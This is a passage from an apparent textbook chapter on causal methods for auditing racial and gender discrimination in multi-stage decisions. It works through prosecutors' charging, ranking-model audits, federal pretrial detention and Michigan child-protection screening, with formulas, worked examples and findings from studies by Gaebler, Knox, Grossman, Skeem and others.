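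The idea goes back to *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011), which proposed studying perceptions of traits such as race instead of the traits themselves, and illustrated this with studies of race in death penalty cases. Unlike race, a perception happens at a particular time. In *Timing Is Everything*, a blog post about the same research, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker under study first perceives the trait.

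A researcher who studies a late decider in a chain can adjust for more of the recorded facts. Greiner and Rubin warn, however, that the researcher can then no longer detect any earlier discrimination that shaped those facts.

The timing rule also limits what an auditor of prosecutors can adjust for. Suppose a prosecutor reads the file, notices the suspect's race, and orders extra laboratory tests mainly when the suspect is Black. The test results come after Z, so the auditor shouldn't adjust for them.

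### The second-stage effect

The main quantity in the framework is the second-stage effect, or in full the second-stage sample average treatment effect:

SATE_M = E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

Here Y is the prosecutor's decision (1 for charges, 0 for none), and the average runs over everyone the police really arrested.

This formula is the same as the one for the controlled direct effect among people the police stopped, but it changes a different perception. Knox and colleagues use a single race variable for the whole encounter, so for a racial stop they have to imagine the officer forced to stop a white civilian. They consider this counterfactual impossible, which is one reason they prefer total effects.

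By the time a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone, an officer has already made the arrest. Auditors therefore only need to imagine a change to the file the prosecutor receives, not a forced arrest. Researchers can run a version of this experiment. In 2019, Robertson, Baughman and Wright gave prosecutors hypothetical cases in which the suspect's race varied at random, and found no evidence of racial bias in charging.

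The second-stage effect leaves out anything the officer did. If an officer falsely writes that a Black suspect was selling drugs, and the prosecutor would charge a suspect of any race based on that report, the effect in that case is zero, even though the suspect has suffered discrimination.

### From the effect to an estimate

Without an experiment, the auditor has to compare different people's files. Gaebler and colleagues show that this comparison works under two assumptions. X stands for the recorded facts other than race.

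*Subset ignorability* came up earlier with the company's ranking model. Applied to the prosecutor, it is:

Y(z, 1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption can hold even if the prosecutor discriminates. It rules out a hidden difference between the Black and white suspects' files that would still lead to different decisions if all the files carried the same marker.

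*Overlap* means that for every combination of recorded facts among the arrested, there is some chance of finding a Black suspect and some chance of finding a white one:

Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0

The derivation takes three steps. First, split the average by type of file, so that the second-stage effect is a weighted average of the effects within each type. Second, use subset ignorability to replace "all arrested people with file type x" by "the Black arrested people with file type x" when averaging Y(b, 1), and by the white ones when averaging Y(w, 1). Overlap guarantees that both groups exist. Third, note that for people whom the prosecutor perceived as Black, Y(b, 1) is simply what the prosecutor did. This leaves only things that the auditor can observe:

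SATE_M = Σₓ (E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]) × Pr(X = x | M = 1)

The auditor sorts the files by type, takes the difference between the Black and white charging rates within each type, and averages these differences, weighting each type by how common it is. Gaebler and colleagues call this the stratified difference in means.

Suppose police arrest 200 Black people and 100 white people, and they arrest Black people on weaker evidence than white people. The prosecutor sees only each suspect's race and whether the evidence in the file is strong or weak.

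| | Black suspects | White suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 70 | 80 |
| Charges in strong files | 63 (90%) | 64 (80%) |
| Weak files | 130 | 20 |
| Charges in weak files | 52 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| All charges | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Based on the overall rates, the prosecutor appears to favour Black suspects by 10.5 points. But the prosecutor is harsher on Black suspects within each type of file, by 10 points when the file is strong and 20 when it is weak. Half of the 300 files are strong and half are weak, so the stratified estimate is 15 points. This estimate is correct even though the arrests were biased, and the auditor needed no information about the people the officers let go.

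Subset ignorability would fail if the prosecutor used information that the auditor couldn't see and that differed between the groups. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that are missing from the auditor's data and more often available in white suspects' cases. A hidden fact that influences charging but is equally common in both groups, given the recorded facts, would not bias the auditor's estimate.

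Overlap would fail if the police arrested only Black people for some offence. The auditor can check for this in the data and drop the files without a counterpart, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining files. Nobody can check subset ignorability this way, because it concerns decisions the prosecutor didn't make.

Lies in the report break neither assumption, because the prosecutor acts on them and the auditor adjusts for them. Discrimination in arrests is a problem only if it is so extreme that some part of the data includes no one from one group.

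### What happens without the officer's report

Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. In the simulation, 30% of the people police encounter are Black. Officers see 30% of the white people and 20% of the Black people dealing drugs. Among the white people, 30% have a past drug conviction, compared with 40% of the Black people. The officer bases the decision to arrest on the person's race and behaviour. The officer may misreport whether the person was dealing, and is more likely to allege dealing if the person is Black. The prosecutor doesn't know what happened, and bases the charging decision on the report, the person's criminal record and their race.

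The simulation varied the officers' bias and the prosecutors' bias separately over five levels each, from 0.20 to 0.40, giving 25 settings. In each setting, it generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people. It estimated the second-stage effect using only the people arrested, first with the officer's report and then without it, and counted how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

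When the analysis adjusted for the report, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time at every level of bias among the officers. Without the report, they contained it only between 1% and 30% of the time, and the estimates were too low on average in every setting. The arrested Black people were less likely to have been dealing, so the reports on them were somewhat weaker. An auditor who adjusts only for criminal record doesn't know this and mistakes the effect of the weaker reports for leniency by the prosecutor.

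The error is smaller than the coverage figures suggest. When the officers' and the prosecutor's bias are both 0.20, the published parameters imply that an auditor without the reports would estimate the prosecutor's bias at about 18.4 points instead of 20. The intervals miss the true value because they are very narrow, since each dataset contains more than 20,000 arrests. An auditor with a few hundred files would have the same 1.6-point error and would hardly notice it. If the officers' bias rises to 0.40, the error grows to about 2.2 points. The officers' discrimination therefore affects an audit of the prosecutor, but only because the auditor lacks the reports.

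### A county's felony arrests

Gaebler and colleagues then applied the method to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The race analysis covers 25,918 cases, 14,686 with a Black suspect and 11,232 with a non-Hispanic white one. The county seems to have recorded Hispanic people as white, so the researchers used surnames to separate the two groups. The gender analysis covers 34,871 cases, 29,283 with a male suspect and 5,588 with a female one.

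For each case they had the suspect's criminal history, the alleged offences, and the place, date and time. They also knew whether the case involved a weapon, a gang or an elderly victim, and whether body-camera footage existed. Few cases match exactly on this many facts, so they used a linear regression instead of the stratified comparison. They checked overlap by predicting each suspect's race or gender from the other facts. For most cases the predicted probabilities were far from 0 and 1, so they kept every case.

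| | Raw charging rates | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 51% and 45% | 0.025 | 0.014 to 0.037 |
| Black compared with white suspects | 51% and 50% | −0.008 | −0.018 to 0.002 |

Prosecutors charged men about 2.5 percentage points more often than women with similar cases, less than half the raw gap of six points. They charged Black suspects 0.8 points less often than similar white suspects, a difference that could be due to chance.

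These are estimates of the second-stage effect only if the recorded facts are enough for subset ignorability to hold. Those facts do predict charging well. Given one case that led to charges and one that didn't, the regression assigns the charged case the higher probability 86% of the time. But Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that prosecutors also had information missing from the dataset, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably doesn't hold exactly.

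They therefore used a method by Cinelli and Hazlett to calculate how much the estimates could change if the regression had left out a relevant fact. The size of the change depends on how much of the remaining variation in charging, and in race or gender, the missing fact would explain. Since nobody knows these amounts, the researchers used the facts they had as a guide. The table shows whether a missing fact as strong as each of those facts could reverse the sign of the estimate.

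| Missing fact as strong as | Men and women | Black and white suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | No | No |
| Whether there was a weapon | No | No |
| District | Borderline | Yes |
| Alleged offences | Borderline | Yes |
| Everything except the alleged offences | Yes | Yes |

The gender result is moderately robust. By Cinelli and Hazlett's formula, an omitted variable could reduce it to zero by explaining a little over 2% of the remaining variation in both gender and charging. Criminal history, for comparison, falls short of that threshold.

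For race, a change of sign means less because the estimate is already close to zero. The size of the effect that could have gone undetected matters more. In the extreme case in the last row, the true effect of being Black could be above 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race and gender have limited effects on charging in this county. Their conclusion seems reasonable if the missing evidence matters about as much as a suspect's criminal record, but much less safe if it matters as much as the offence itself.

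Other studies give mixed support. MacDonald and Raphael found that prosecutors in San Francisco charged white people slightly more often than similar Black people. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied a district attorney's office that hid suspects' race from prosecutors in some cases, and also found little sign of disparate treatment. But Rehavi and Starr, who followed nearly 40,000 people through the federal system, found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a main cause of the gap between Black and white sentences. The county study covers only whether prosecutors file any charge, not which charge they file.

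Even a reliable estimate of zero would not rule out an unjustified disparate impact. Prosecutors charged 748 of the 1,637 drug possession arrests in the county data, at nearly the same rate for Black and white suspects. Of the people they charged, 464 (62%) were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues argue that such charges have an unjustified disparate impact if prosecuting drug crimes doesn't serve the community's goals, whatever the prosecutors' motives.

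### Does the method rely on luck?

Knox and colleagues replied to this approach on 24 August 2020, before the final article came out in 2022. They were answering a June 2020 draft, *Deconstructing Claims of Post-Treatment Bias in Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Shroff and colleagues, 2020), and three short notes that followed it within days. The draft is much more combative than the final article. In it, Gaebler, Shroff and colleagues accuse Knox and colleagues of a mathematical error, treating sufficient conditions as necessary. They also maintain that the results hold "unaltered" whether there are two deciders or only one, which means the results also cover police use of force.

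Knox and colleagues conceded that some of their wording about "necessary" assumptions could mislead out of context. But they argued that subset ignorability is a much stronger assumption than it appears. If officers stop Black and white people by different standards, the two groups' stops contain different mixtures of always-stops and racial stops. Even if officers encounter both groups in comparable circumstances, subset ignorability requires the two mixtures to have exactly the same average potential for force.

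The jaywalking example from the previous section fails this test badly. If officers treated everyone they stopped as white, they would use force in about 14% of the scenes where they stopped Black people and 40% of those where they stopped white people. Adding the offence to the records would only replace this problem with a failure of overlap.

Knox and colleagues prove that if the encounters themselves also differ in unrecorded ways, subset ignorability can hold only when the resulting omitted-variable bias exactly cancels the post-treatment bias. They call this a knife-edge condition. If the relevant quantities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero.

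An example in an appendix to Gaebler and colleagues' paper inadvertently illustrates the point. There are four equally common types of case. Police arrest every Black person in types 1 and 3, and half of the white people in each of types 1 and 2. Prosecutors charge only in type 1. Half of each group's arrests are therefore of type 1, so subset ignorability holds. This proves that Knox and colleagues' conditions aren't strictly necessary. But if police arrested 60% of the white people in type 2 instead of 50%, subset ignorability would no longer hold.

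The objection is much weaker when the second decider sees only a file. Suppose two files have identical contents, but one comes from an arrest the officer would have made regardless of the suspect's race and the other from an arrest the officer made only because the suspect was Black. The prosecutor can't tell which is which, so has no basis for treating them differently. Among files with the same contents, every kind of arrest therefore has the same potential for charges, and the mix of arrests doesn't matter. Both biases are zero, so they don't need to cancel.

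Knox and colleagues grant that the bias disappears if the unrecorded factors behind the first decision have no influence on the second, but they argue that researchers can't simply assume this in observational data. When a prosecutor has only the file and the auditor has all of it, the way the office works gives the auditor a reason to believe this condition holds.

Real prosecutors often know more than that. They may telephone the arresting officer, or know from experience which officers exaggerate. They may watch the body-camera footage, while the county dataset records only that the footage exists. In each case, the officer's suspicion can influence the prosecutor in a way the auditor can't see. But the resulting error needn't be large, because a slightly wrong assumption usually shifts the estimate only slightly. In the simulation, losing the report added an error of about two points.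 The error was much larger in the jaywalking example, where the naive estimate was −20 points and the controlled direct effect among the stopped was 7.

When one person makes both decisions, discrimination in the second is hard both to define and to estimate. An officer who has already seen a civilian can't easily form a new perception of their race before deciding whether to use force. Gaebler and colleagues mention possible exceptions, such as a driver whose licence bears a name the officer didn't expect. Even then, the officer still has whatever suspicion prompted the stop, which the records don't contain. In the 2022 article, they accept that measuring discrimination is challenging when one person makes both decisions, and they single out officers' use of force. The two teams therefore ended up closer on policing than they were in the summer of 2020.

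A separate criticism is that it may be impossible to change Z alone. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues that people often perceive race together with other relevant features of a situation, so trying to separate their effects is misguided. For example, a prosecutor might find the same sentence about a suspect reaching into a pocket more alarming if the suspect is Black. The second-stage effect includes this harsher reading, because the prosecutor reads the sentence after perceiving race. A file whose street names and nicknames already suggest the suspect's race is harder to deal with. If the experimenter changes only the word "Black", the prosecutor may not believe it, but changing the street as well changes the facts of the case.

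### When the second decider is a model

This approach works best when the auditor can list all the information the decider had. That is never quite possible with a prosecutor, but it may be with a scoring model. In the company example, if the company logs every input exactly as the ranking model received it, a manager's private opinion can affect the score only through those logged inputs. Subset ignorability then follows from how the system works, even if the managers and the filter were biased.

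An auditor who can run the model can submit each logged file twice, once with each marker, and observe both potential outcomes instead of comparing different people. Overlap among the real candidates no longer matters, since the auditor can create the missing counterpart. If the model's output varies from run to run, the auditor can average over many runs. An auditor who has only the logs can still use the stratified comparison, but it requires overlap, so it can't be made for kinds of file that only one group has.

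Some of the difficulties with prosecutors remain. The log has to include everything that can change the score, such as documents the system looks up while scoring or instructions that differ between posts. The derivation also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how the decider perceives anyone else. A model that ranks candidates against each other for a fixed number of places violates this assumption, so the auditor has to specify whether to switch one candidate's marker or everyone's. The auditor must also decide what counts as the marker when a name, a school or a postcode can suggest the same characteristic.

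If a recruiter makes the final choice after seeing the score, the complete log covers only the model. The recruiter may have met the candidate or spoken to the manager, so an audit of the recruiter's decision is missing information, just as an audit of a prosecutor's decision is.

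## From patrol to pretrial detention: moving the start back

A prosecutor receives a case file near the end of a long series of decisions. Commanders send officers to patrol an area, where an officer spots someone, stops them and arrests them. A prosecutor then charges them, and a court may detain them until trial. An auditor could imagine changing the person's perceived race at any of these stages.

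Gaebler and colleagues argue that the difference between the total effect and the second-stage effect results largely from where the analyst starts describing the process. So far the two have looked like different kinds of measure, one for the whole process and one for its last step.

### One effect with two names

Suppose an analyst begins with everyone the police have stopped. The first stage is the arrest (M) and the second is the charge (Y). The total effect has the same formula as before, averaged over the people stopped:

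TE = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

Now suppose the analyst begins one stage earlier, with everyone an officer spots. The first stage is now the stop, S, and the second stage is everything after it. Let Y\*(z, 1) be the charging result for someone whom the police stop and whom both the officer and the prosecutor then perceive as belonging to group z. The second-stage effect is:

SATE_S = E[Y\*(b, 1) − Y\*(w, 1) | S = 1]

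These are the same quantity, because Y\*(z, 1) is another way of writing Y(z, M(z)) and everyone who was stopped was spotted first. The analyst can move the start back as many times as they like. For example, a total effect that starts at the stop, among people officers spot, is also a second-stage effect in a description that begins with everyone walking through the neighbourhood.

A made-up example shows what this does and doesn't make equal. Officers stop 20% of the people they spot and perceive as Black, and 10% of those they perceive as white. They arrest 50% and 30% of the people they stop, respectively, and prosecutors charge 60% and 50% of those arrested. To keep the arithmetic simple, a person's chances at each stage depend only on perceived race.

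| Perceived race changes before | Average over | Charged if seen as Black | Charged if seen as white | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge | People arrested | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| The arrest | People stopped | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 2 |
| The stop | People spotted | 6% | 1.5% | 4.5 points | 4 |

An analyst who starts with the people stopped would call the 15-point effect a total effect, and one who starts with the people spotted would call it a second-stage effect. Under either name it covers the same thing, and it is a different effect from the 10 points above it and the 4.5 points below it.

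It also doesn't change the data an analyst needs. Estimating the 15-point effect requires records of stops that ended without an arrest. An analyst who had only the arrest files would see charging rates of 60% and 50% and report a 10-point effect. Gaebler and colleagues warn that this would be post-treatment bias, because the arrest now comes after the change in perception.

The example also shows that an earlier start doesn't always produce a larger percentage-point difference. The difference falls to 4.5 points in the last row because police and prosecutors never charge most of the people officers spot, whatever their race, but the ratio keeps rising. An auditor who reports only the difference could therefore make the most discriminatory stretch of the process look like the least discriminatory.

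### Whether any start is the right one

Gaebler and colleagues hold that there is no statistical reason to prefer one stage over another as the starting point. They also decline to rank the effects measured from different starting points by moral importance, because each suits a different purpose.

They also argue that even a total effect takes earlier discrimination as given, because something always came before its starting point. For example, the officer may be patrolling that neighbourhood because of its racial composition. Even birth isn't an ultimate starting point, they argue, because the race of the child's parents was settled earlier and may also matter. They add that comparisons across generations may be critical for understanding systemic discrimination.

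Knox and colleagues replied that their ideal experiment puts a different person into an existing encounter, which has a clear beginning. The experiment never assigns a race to anyone, at birth or later.

The reply shows that an encounter is a coherent starting point, but not that it is the only one. A researcher can just as easily imagine replacing one suspect's file with another's on a prosecutor's desk. Substitution seems to require a decision-maker who is about to perceive someone and a situation that would exist without that particular person. Birth meets neither requirement, and a point halfway through one officer's handling of one civilian is doubtful too. Knox and colleagues object that starting there amounts to assuming that officers forget a civilian's race after the stop and then perceive it afresh.

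The groups may not be comparable even when the starting point is well defined. In a random sample of a neighbourhood's residents, for example, the Black and white people might differ in income or in other ways that affect how officers treat them.

### Objections to effects of perceived race

Defining any of these effects requires assuming that an auditor can change a decider's perception of race without changing the other facts. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, because they think perceived race shapes how people interpret the other facts.

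They illustrate this with an imaginary society that divides people into witches and muggles. When a woman with a pointed hat and a warty nose waves a stick and mutters, an onlooker sees a witch casting a spell. If she has a flat hat and no warts, the onlooker sees someone moving a branch and talking to herself. A researcher who varied the hat and warts might claim to have changed the woman's group and held her behaviour fixed, but the onlooker would describe two different kinds of behaviour.

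The same thing can happen with a criminal file. Suppose a Black suspect and a white suspect both have no prior arrests. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest may find the clean record more surprising in the Black suspect's file. Or suppose the police arrested both in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black suspect and odd for the white one. Giving the suspects identical files makes them match on the recorded facts but can make them differ in how unusual those facts seem to the prosecutor.

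Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this undermines the distinction between discrimination at one stage and the accumulated effects of earlier stages. Gaebler and colleagues treat earlier discrimination as something that affects who gets arrested and what the file contains. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that it also affects what prosecutors believe about Black people. An auditor who starts at the charging decision therefore can't exclude all the effects of earlier discrimination, because some of them act through the prosecutor's beliefs.

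They want researchers to say openly what they think race is and which facts they think entitle two people to the same treatment, rather than give up testing for discrimination. Suppose that, among suspects with the same number of prior arrests, prosecutors charge white suspects more often than Black suspects. Whether this is discrimination against white people depends on how prosecutors ought to treat an arrest record that may itself reflect discriminatory policing, a question we can't answer with statistics.

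The objection concerns what the result means, not whether the measurement is valid. A researcher can still change the race listed in a set of case files and measure whether prosecutors charge at the same rate. The dispute matters most when the difference is zero. That result shows that prosecutors treated records that differed only in race the same way, but someone who thinks they should have discounted some of the arrests in those records won't take it as proof of fairness.

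### Race as a higher-level cause

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, agree that race may partly consist of social facts, but they still think it can cause worse treatment. They see a difficulty in modeling this, because causal models require *modularity*, meaning that one variable can be changed without thereby changing another. If names and schooling are part of what race is, then race, names and schooling can't be separate variables in one model. Replacing race with perceived race raises the same problem, because perceptions of race are just as entangled with perceptions of names and schools.

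They solve this by using two models at different levels of detail. They borrow an example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. In one model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson or scarlet, and in the other, it pecks because the object is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so colour and shade don't belong in the same model. But each model works by itself, and an *alignment* links them by recording which shades count as red.

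The alignment has to be *causally consistent*, which means that changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model must give the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the simpler model. The bird passes this test because it pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue.

Race would work in the same way, as a simplified description of a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and so on. An experimenter who changes the name on a CV from Greg to Jamal changes one of these details and the race an employer is likely to infer. Changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, might also change the inferred race. It would make sense to speak of a single effect of race if employers reacted to both changes in about the same way, but misleading if they reacted very differently. Mossé and colleagues regard this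 as largely an empirical question and leave it open.

They also concede that someone still has to decide which details should change along with race or sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court considered a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, and a causal model can represent either, but it doesn't show which one to use.

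This seems a good answer to the claim that race can't be a cause, but an auditor still has to judge what to hold equal. That judgement has large practical consequences in pretrial detention.

### Three actors and two hearings

In *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023) studied how one US federal district court decides whether to detain people before trial. Detention involves at least three actors, though earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a single decision by a judge.

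The court holds an initial hearing within 48 hours of an arrest, where a federal prosecutor, called an assistant US attorney, decides whether to ask for detention. By statute, some charges entitle the prosecutor to a full detention hearing, including violent offences and drug offences with a maximum sentence of ten years or more. If the prosecutor asks for a hearing in these cases, the judge must hold the defendant until it takes place, typically within three business days. To get a hearing on other charges, the prosecutor has to show a serious risk that the defendant will flee or obstruct justice.

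Between the hearings, an officer from the Pretrial Services Agency investigates the defendant and recommends release or detention. The judge then considers this recommendation along with the arguments from both sides. Defendants can also consent to detention at any point, for instance to gain time to prepare a stronger case for release.

The researchers had records from October 2009 to October 2019 and limited the main analysis to 4,809 cases with US citizen defendants, of whom 40% were white, 35% Black and 25% Hispanic. The court released 73% of the white defendants at some point before trial, compared with 52% of the Hispanic and 48% of the Black defendants. But the white defendants had shorter criminal records and lower risk scores on average, so these figures alone don't show discrimination.

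### Included-variable bias

A conventional test for disparate treatment adjusts for everything the researcher can observe, in the hope that only the effect of perceived race will remain. Grossman and colleagues ran this test, adjusting for the specific charges, criminal history, age, sex, judge, city, date and several risk scores. They also ran a second test, which adjusts for risk alone:

Decision = (a constant for each racial group) + γ × risk

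Here γ is the coefficient on risk, and the difference between two groups' constants is the disparity among equally risky people. The reasoning is that the law allows pretrial detention mainly to protect the public and ensure that defendants come to court. If two defendants are equally risky in both respects, no other difference between them justifies detaining only one. This tests for disparate impact, since any gap that risk doesn't justify counts as a disparity.

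Adding more controls to the second test can bias it. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem, *included-variable bias*, in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. It occurs when an analyst adjusts for a factor that should not bear on the decision, which hides the disparity that arises through that factor.

Suppose 100 Hispanic and 100 white defendants all pose the same risk. Sixty of the Hispanic defendants and 30 of the white defendants face a charge that entitles the prosecutor to a hearing. The prosecutor asks for detention in 80% of the cases with such a charge and 20% of the others, regardless of race. The prosecutor therefore seeks detention for 56 Hispanic defendants and 38 white ones, a gap of 18 percentage points among equally risky people. An analyst who also adjusts for the charge will find no gap.

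Both results are correct answers to different questions. The prosecutor in this example doesn't respond to perceived race, so an audit for disparate treatment that starts at the request for detention should find none. But the rule about charges puts more Hispanic people in jail even though the groups don't differ in risk, and adjusting for the charge hides this.

Federal prosecutors generally choose the charges. If they choose harsher ones for Hispanic suspects because of perceived race, an audit that starts at the choice of charge should count the resulting detentions as disparate treatment. Adjusting for the charge would then introduce post-treatment bias, because the charge is fixed after the audit's starting point. The same adjustment can also cause included-variable bias if the charge doesn't justify the detention decision.

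Jung and colleagues propose a three-step procedure that addresses bias from both omitted and included variables. The analyst estimates how well each possible decision would serve the decision-maker's objective, measures disparities after adjusting for that estimate alone, and then calculates how much unmeasured factors could change those disparities. The procedure works only where the objective is clear and measurable, as it more or less is in pretrial detention.

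### Where the disparity entered

The table gives Grossman and colleagues' estimates of the gap between each group and white defendants, in percentage points. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Hispanic, same risk | Hispanic, all recorded facts | Black, same risk | Black, all recorded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor asks for detention | +12.0 | +3.1 | +4.2 | −0.3† |
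| Release at the initial hearing | −13.2 | −3.5 | −2.7† | +0.8† |
| Release later, if not released then | +0.2† | −2.8† | −1.4† | +0.7† |
| Release at any point | −5.9 | −3.8 | −1.6† | +1.4† |

The conventional test, run only on the final outcome, would have shown that Hispanic defendants were about 4 percentage points less likely to be released than similar white defendants. Among equally risky defendants, the gap at the initial hearing was 13 percentage points.

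One problem is that the test measures only the final outcome. At the initial hearing, 23% of Hispanic defendants were released, compared with 53% of white defendants, but many of the others were released a few days later. By the end, the gap among equally risky defendants had narrowed to 6 percentage points. The test doesn't count the extra days in jail, even though Grossman and colleagues argue that detention does most of its harm at the beginning.

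The other reason is the adjustment for charges. Prosecutors asked for detention in 85% of cases where the statute entitled them to a hearing and in 30% of the rest. Hispanic defendants were 15 percentage points more likely than equally risky white defendants to face an entitling charge. Adding entitlement to the risk-adjusted test reduced the Hispanic gap in prosecutors' requests from 12 points to 7. The court detained the defendant in 98% of the cases where prosecutors asked for it, so a disparity in requests almost automatically became a disparity in detention.

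For the final outcome, the choice of controls matters less than the choice of stage. The two estimates for Hispanic defendants, 5.9 and 3.8 points, differ by about 2 points, and each has a standard error of nearly 2. At the initial hearing, the two methods differ by almost 10 points.

The pretrial officers' recommendations followed a different pattern. Officers were 5 points less likely to recommend release for Black defendants than for equally risky white ones, apparently because they gave weight to past violations of probation or parole. Black defendants were 12 points more likely than equally risky white defendants to have such a violation on record, which may partly reflect closer supervision. Yet the researchers found no significant racial gap in judges' subsequent release decisions. They suggest that judges know enough about a defendant to correct a skewed recommendation at the detention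 hearing, but not at the initial hearing. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the estimated gap in releases was still 2.3 points, with a standard error of 2.4.

These findings also depend on how well the risk score measures risk. Grossman and colleagues' main score uses criminal history, age and the type of offence, but not other things a judge might know, such as gang membership. The score may also suffer from label bias if police catch some groups' violations more often than others'. With three alternative measures of risk, the Hispanic gap at the initial hearing ranged from 11 to 20 points, so that finding looks solid. The results for Black defendants are less stable. Their gap at the initial hearing was significant with two of the three alternatives, at 4 and 7 points. The 4-point gap in prosecutors' requests shrank to about 2 points and was no longer significant when the researchers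 let the effect of risk follow a curve.

None of this proves that anyone broke the law. As Grossman and colleagues note, US federal law prohibits disparate impact in areas such as employment, credit and housing, but has no broad ban in criminal justice. The results do suggest that retraining judges would do little about the gap, which arises largely from prosecutors' requests and a statute. The researchers propose reconsidering the statute and giving prosecutors and judges a risk estimate before the initial hearing, as many other federal districts already do.

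They also estimated what would have happened if the court had released everyone with a criminal history score of 4 or lower, in addition to those it did release. About 750 more people would have gone free over the ten years, with about 100 more missed court dates, rearrests or revoked bonds. If the newly released defendants' odds of such an event were ten times higher than estimated, there would have been about 350 more of these events.

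### Criminal history in 81 districts

A single court may be unusual. Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp (2023), in *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform*, examined officers' recommendations on 149,815 defendants in 81 federal districts. Officers were 34% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones. (This is a relative difference, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage points above.)

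The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the disparity passed through each factor. Up to 79% passed through what they call institutionalised factors, meaning pretrial policy, rather than personal ones such as an officer's implicit racism. Most of the disparity passed through criminal history alone.

How much of this disparity counts as disparate treatment depends on where the audit starts. If it starts when the pretrial officer first perceives the defendant's race, criminal history is already fixed, and the auditor should adjust for it. Perhaps a fifth of the disparity would then remain as a possible effect of the officer's perception. If the audit starts with the police patrols that helped produce the criminal record, adjusting for the record would remove much of what the auditor wants to measure.

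The 79% also needs some care as a measure of how much policy is to blame. Skeem and colleagues found that racial disparities were largest in ambiguous cases, including those where the defendant had little or no criminal record, so the effect of perceived race seems to vary with criminal history. As in the company example, an interaction like this means that the direct and indirect effects don't simply sum to the total, and each path's share probably depends on how the analyst handles the interaction.

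Criminal history does help to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, so leaving it out altogether would risk omitted-variable bias, but including every old arrest or minor violation would risk included-variable bias. Skeem and colleagues recommend limiting the definition of criminal history to the parts of a record that demonstrably predict violence or failure to appear, and capping the weight officers give it. They expect training to help in cases where officers have a lot of discretion, but think policy changes could achieve more.

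## Child protection: measuring two stages at once

Grossman and colleagues compared defendants with similar risk scores, but a score built from recorded facts can leave out things a judge knows. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023), Baron, Doyle and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing Black and white children in Michigan's child protection system who would have had the same outcome if left at home. They made this comparison at two consecutive stages.

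### From the hotline to foster care

Anyone in Michigan who suspects child abuse or neglect can call a state hotline. A screener in Detroit or Grand Rapids takes the call, which lasts about 15 minutes, and decides whether to pass it on for investigation. Screeners pass on about 60% of calls. A local investigator then has up to 30 days to interview the family and others, and decides whether the child should go into foster care. Placing a child in care requires a court petition, but supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the investigator. Investigators remove about 3.4% of the children whose cases they investigate, or 2% of all children reported to the hotline. Children who are removed spend an average of 17 months in care.

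Families can't choose their screener or investigator, who mostly can't choose their cases either. The hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most investigations in rotation. Economists call this *quasi-random assignment*. Among calls on the same day and shift, or investigations in the same ZIP code and year, the screener or investigator a family gets should be unrelated to the family's characteristics, even though no one assigns cases by lottery.

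Baron and colleagues dropped the main exceptions, which were sexual abuse cases and repeat reports. Their samples contain 206,570 calls to 162 screeners from 2017 to 2019, and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators from 2008 to 2019.

### Same prospects, different files

Under state guidelines, investigators should remove a child only if the child would be at imminent risk at home. Baron and colleagues therefore measure *unwarranted disparity*, a difference between groups in decisions about people with the same potential for the outcome the decision is meant to prevent.

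Let H be 1 if a child would suffer further maltreatment when left at home, and 0 if not. R is the child's recorded race, and S is the screener's decision (1 for passing on the call). The screeners' disparity among children with a given value of H is:

E[S | R = b, H = h] − E[S | R = w, H = h]

The overall disparity averages the gap for H = 1 and the gap for H = 0, weighting each by the share of children it covers. The investigators' disparity has the same form, with the removal decision D in place of S, but covers only children whose calls the screeners passed to investigators. The whole system's disparity uses S × D as the decision and covers all calls. S × D is 1 only if the screener passes the call to an investigator and the investigator removes the child.

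Unwarranted disparity compares different children, whose files may have little in common, while the total effect and the controlled direct effect both keep the child the same and change how a decider perceives the child's race. If Black families have unstable housing more often, a rule of removing every child in such a home would create an unwarranted disparity without anyone responding to race, as the rule about charges did in the pretrial example.

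Conversely, two children with identical files can have different values of H, because a file doesn't determine what will happen to a child. An auditor looking for disparate treatment would compare these two children, while Baron and colleagues would put them in separate groups.

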